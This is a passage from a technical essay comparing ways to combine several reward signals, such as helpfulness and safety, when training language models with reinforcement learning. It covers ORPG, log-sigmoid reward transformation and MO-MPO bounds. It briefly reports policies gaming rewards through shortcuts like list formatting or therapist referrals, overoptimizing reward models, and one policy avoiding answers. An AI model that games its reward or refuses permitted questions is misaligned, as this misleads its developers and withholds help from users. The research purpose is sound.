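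Arrow's impossibility theorem suggests that no complete repair exists. Under the theorem, a deterministic voting system cannot both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter always decides. Variance voting respects unanimity, since a weighted sum with positive weights rises whenever one theory's score rises and no other's falls, so irrelevant options must sometimes affect its choice.

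The theorem does not apply to random voting. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, base their preferred method on a form of it called proportional chances voting. Ecoffet and Lehman object that random voting gives even a theory with 0.1% credence some chance of determining the action, including an action that is catastrophic according to all the other theories. If the agent picked a theory at random at every step, with probabilities equal to the credences, it would have a 63% chance of picking that theory at least once in 1,000 steps.

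## Three alternatives to dividing by the standard deviation

Under variance voting, the presence of an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others wins, because every option counts towards the standard deviation. A developer can avoid or reduce this problem by fixing each reward's scale before training, by scoring each response against a reference, or by limiting how far each reward can move the policy. Someone still has to decide how the rewards compare, by choosing a calibration set, a reference score or a set of bounds.

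### A frozen scale and separate gradients

*ORPG* (September 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a helpfulness score and a safety score. It turns them into advantages in three steps.

1. Calibrate each score with fixed statistics, estimated on 512 held-out prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions.
2. Subtract the group's mean from each calibrated score, giving B₁ for helpfulness and B₂ for safety.
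3. Divide both by the same number, √Var(B₁ + B₂), computed from the current responses.

The calibration is fixed, so a point of helpfulness offsets the same amount of safety in these advantages throughout training. The divisor in step 3 changes, but it is the same for both rewards, so it affects only the size of the update.

Suppose two of four responses have calibrated scores of 1 for helpfulness and −0.1 for safety, and the other two have −1 and 0.1. Standardizing each reward within the group, as GDPO does, gives the first two responses z-scores of 1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and the other two the reverse. The z-scores cancel, so the policy learns nothing from this group. *ORPG* divides both scores by 0.9, so the more helpful responses get 1.11 for helpfulness and −0.11 for safety. A fifth response with a very low safety score would change the divisor and the means but not the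 order of the other four.

*ORPG* then computes a separate gradient for each reward, the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise that reward. Adding the two gradients would give the same update as adding the advantages, except where clipping affects the two rewards differently. Clipping limits how far an update can shift a token's probability.

*ORPG* computes separate gradients mainly so that it can rebalance them. Let the gradients have lengths n₁ and n₂ and directions u₁ and u₂, with cosine c between them. If c is not negative, *ORPG* mixes the plain sum, n₁u₁ + n₂u₂, with the more even combination √n₁u₁ + √n₂u₂, rescaled to the same length as the sum. The even combination gets a share of 0.25c. With lengths of 4 and 1 and a cosine of 0.6, the ratio between the two contributions falls from 4 to about 3.5, and the update turns by about one degree. The exchange rate is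 not completely fixed, because the weaker gradient gets some extra weight.

If c is negative, *ORPG* removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. This happened in 19% of updates in the last third of training and never before that.

The table gives average scores on three sets of test prompts.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
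| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| With conflict removal only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| With rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Full *ORPG* | 5.589 | 6.904 |

The third row comes closest to testing the frozen calibration. Its safety score is higher than GDPO's, and its helpfulness is about the same. Separate clipping may explain some of the difference in safety, and the paper does not test the calibration alone.

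Most of the remaining gain came from rebalancing, which is surprising if it typically changes an update's direction by only about a degree. The variation between runs is also strangely small, with average helpfulness having a standard deviation of 0.0004 across three *ORPG* training runs, compared with 0.073 when the gradients were simply added. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, and this experiment had no KL penalty, so some of the improvement could be overoptimization. These results need independent replication.

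*ORPG* was also tested on mathematics, with correctness as the main reward and length as a side reward. It standardizes the correctness reward as GRPO does, but it computes the length reward by comparing correct answers only with each other and does not divide the result by anything. The trained model solved 66.7% of problems using 2,554 tokens per answer, compared with 65.5% and 3,165 tokens before training. GDPO reached 59.3% with 1,392 tokens. Adding the separate gradients without rebalancing them gave 66.0% with 2,400 tokens, so the accuracy gain over GDPO probably comes more from the length reward's design than from rebalancing.

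If the fixed statistics in the helpfulness and safety experiment include a standard deviation, as is usual, the choice of calibration prompts sets the weight of a point of safety relative to a point of helpfulness. Alpaca's instructions rarely invite a harmful answer. If safety scores had a standard deviation of 1 on these instructions and 3 on riskier prompts, calibrating on the riskier prompts would give a point of safety a third of the weight it has when calibrating on Alpaca.

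Frozen statistics can also go out of date as the policy changes, but they don't have to. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward calibrated once on other models' answers stayed accurate as the policy changed, although the paper calibrated probabilities of correctness rather than means and standard deviations.

### Scoring against a reference response

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define a response as good on one criterion, such as helpfulness, if people would prefer it to a reference response. They then derive a reward that favours responses that are good on every criterion.

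1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response y is good on count i is pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ))), where rᵢ is its score and rᵢʳᵉᶠ is the reference score for the same prompt.
2. The goal is to sample from the starting model's responses, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, each response should then have a probability proportional to π₀(y)pᵢ. Raising pᵢ to the power 1/β controls how strongly training favours good responses.
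3. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y)exp(u/β), where u is the reward. The two expressions match if u = ln pᵢ.
4. With several counts, assume that people's judgments on each are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. The probability of being good on all of them is then p₁ × p₂ × …, and its logarithm is ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ….

The combined reward is a plain sum of transformed scores. Subtracting the reference score, as in rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ, cancels a reward model's arbitrary offset because both scores are for the same prompt. The transformation also makes further gains add less to the combined reward once a response beats the reference.

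| Lead over the reference | Probability of being good | Transformed score | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | −3.05 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 95.3% | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 99.8% | −0.002 | 0.002 |

In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. The smaller change seems right because the reward model probably cannot reliably distinguish two such responses.

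With two rewards, a small further gain in reward i raises the combined score (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − pⱼ) times as much as the same gain in reward j. This ratio depends on the response. A response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 has the same sum of raw scores as one with 0.45 and 0.99, but its chance of being good on both counts is 81% rather than 45%. Unlike a veto, the transformation lets one reward compensate for another, but only up to a point. If one probability halves, the other has to double to keep the combined score the same, which is impossible if that other probability is already above 50%.

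The independence assumption can fail. If a response has a 50% chance of approval on each of two criteria, the formula gives a 25% chance of approval on both. The true figure could be 50% if the same people approve on both, or 0% if no one does. The rewards don't measure this overlap. If two rewards measured the same quality, the formula would also count it twice, as summing z-scores does.

The method also depends on the scale of the scores, which dividing by the standard deviation would remove. If a reward model's scores all double, a lead of 1 becomes a lead of 2, and the probability of being good rises from 73% to 88%. Score differences correspond to probabilities when the reward model is trained on human comparisons, but not when the scores come from a readability formula.

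For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. When they combined the two rewards, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the median for best-of-n sampling and to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning. They chose these levels based on the weights that had worked best in a weighted sum of raw scores, so the reference acts much like a weight. For a response that scores 1 point above the reference, raising the reference by 1 point almost doubles the reward gained from a small improvement in its score.

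The percentile estimate uses a predicted mean and standard deviation for each prompt. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the 75th percentile is about 2.7. This method uses the standard deviation to set the point where gains start to shrink, rather than to divide the scores.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With a single reward, policies trained on the transformed reward had a higher win rate than those trained on the raw reward at every level of KL divergence, according to two separate judges. They also relied less on shortcuts such as turning answers into lists or telling users to see a therapist. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all rewards for a given prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every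 prompt made results worse.

When both rewards were used together, the transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores. A response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformation is based on a similar definition of success, so the test favours it. A developer who would accept slightly worse harmlessness for much better helpfulness might have judged the same responses differently.

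Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tried a related transformation on the harmlessness reward. Below a threshold, each point lost lowers the transformed reward by 2 points. Above it, the transformed reward grows logarithmically. Excluding ties, a language model judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a plain sum of rewards 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Without the steeper penalty, helpfulness fell to 7%, because the policy often avoided answering. Without the flattening above the threshold, harmlessness fell to 65% and helpfulness rose to 60%. The flattening, which the log-sigmoid shares, therefore mattered less here than the penalty. The threshold, chosen by search, was 0 for every prompt, so each prompt's offset affects the result.

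Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several transformations of a single reward. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's, adjusting for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
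| Log-sigmoid, reference at the 85th percentile | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, without the logarithm | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented most of the collapse that standardization allowed, but the model was still slightly worse after training than before. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should be bounded, as the sigmoid is between 0 and 1. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit. They found that the sigmoid helped less under GRPO.

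Their experiments used only one reward, and without the logarithm, the sum of several rewards would no longer reflect the chance of being good on every count. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but the chance of being good on both counts is 1% for the first pair and 25% for the second.

### Limiting how far each reward moves the policy

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduces MO-MPO, a method developed for robots whose objectives have different units, such as running speed and energy use. The developer sets a bound εₖ on how far objective k may move the policy in each update, instead of giving the objective a weight.

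1. Estimate Qₖ(s, a), the total future reward k after action a in state s, assuming that the combined policy acts afterwards.
2. For each objective, find the action distribution qₖ with the highest average Qₖ whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most εₖ.
3. Fit one new policy to all these distributions, with a further limit on the overall change.

If π is the current policy, the solution to step 2 is

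qₖ(a|s) = π(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a)/ηₖ)/Z,

where the algorithm chooses ηₖ so that the divergence just reaches the bound. Multiplying reward k by 20 multiplies Qₖ by 20. The original qₖ is still the best distribution within the bound, so ηₖ also rises by a factor of 20 and the two factors cancel.

Suppose a policy chooses between A and B with equal probability, and objective 1 gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. With a bound of 0.01, η₁ is 3.5 and the distribution q₁ gives A a probability of 57.1%. If A's score were 20, η₁ would be 70 and the probability would still be 57.1%. If objective 2 gives B the higher score and has a bound of 0.002, its distribution gives A a probability of 46.8%. Ignoring the limit on the overall change, the fitted policy is the average of the two distributions, so it chooses A 52% of the time.

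For small bounds, this is close to standardization after all. The divergence is then approximately σₖ²/(2ηₖ²), where σₖ² is the variance of Qₖ over the policy's actions, averaged over states. Setting this equal to εₖ gives ηₖ = σₖ/√(2εₖ), so

Qₖ/ηₖ = √(2εₖ) × Qₖ/σₖ.

MO-MPO measures each objective in units of its standard deviation, σₖ, and gives it a weight of √(2εₖ). Ecoffet and Lehman's agent uses almost the same σₖ, except that it counts all available actions equally, while MO-MPO weights them by how often the policy takes them. An action like doomsday therefore loses most of its influence on σₖ once the policy stops choosing it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe MO-MPO as a form of adaptive normalization that works for any preferences, not just equal ones. Like standardization, it also magnifies trivial differences, because ηₖ shrinks until those differences change the policy as much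 as the bound εₖ allows.

The first test of reward scale used a problem with three actions and two objectives. Multiplying the first reward by 20 made a policy trained on a weighted sum of the rewards always favour the first objective, even when the weights favoured the second, but it did not change MO-MPO's choices.

In larger tasks, they trained policies with many different weights or bounds and measured the hypervolume, which is the size of the region of trade-offs that the policies cover. A larger hypervolume is better.

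| Task | Hypervolume of MO-MPO relative to weighted sums |
|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid, speed and energy | +18% |
| Same task, energy penalty multiplied by 10 | +165% |
| Robot hand touching a block gently | +1% |
| Robot hand turning a dial gently | +7% |
| Humanoid imitating recorded movements | −12% |

The large gain in the second row depends on keeping the old weights after changing the penalty's scale. A developer who knew about the change could recover the original trade-off by dividing the penalty's weight by 10. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute the weighted sum's larger hypervolume in the last row to policies that gave one objective far too much or too little priority.

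One acknowledged limitation is that finding a range of trade-offs requires training many policies. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead trains a single policy that takes the desired trade-off as an input. The researchers applied this approach to learning from recorded data, where the policy has to earn reward while staying close to the recorded actions. At its best settings, the approach outperformed weighted sums, possibly because training on many trade-offs also regularizes the policy.

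Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest setting the bounds between 0.001 and 0.1, with equal bounds for equally important objectives. Larger values can make training unstable and smaller ones can slow it down, but the final policy depends mostly on the ratio between the bounds. In a treasure-hunting game, similar ratios led to similar choices of treasure whether the bound on the time objective was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05. The main task should have a higher bound than penalties for energy or force, or the robot may learn to stand still.

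Under the small-bound formula, an objective's weight grows with the square root of its bound, so a bound five times as large gives only about 2.2 times as much weight, and doubling the weight requires four times the bound. The bound also applies to each update separately, so an objective with a small bound can still move the policy a long way over thousands of updates if nothing counteracts it.

Bounds are useful when a developer knows which objective matters more but not the rewards' scales, and less useful when the exchange rate between objectives is already known. For example, if a warehouse earns a fixed amount per delivered parcel and pays a known price for electricity, a weighted sum can express that trade-off directly, but no fixed set of bounds is guaranteed to capture it.
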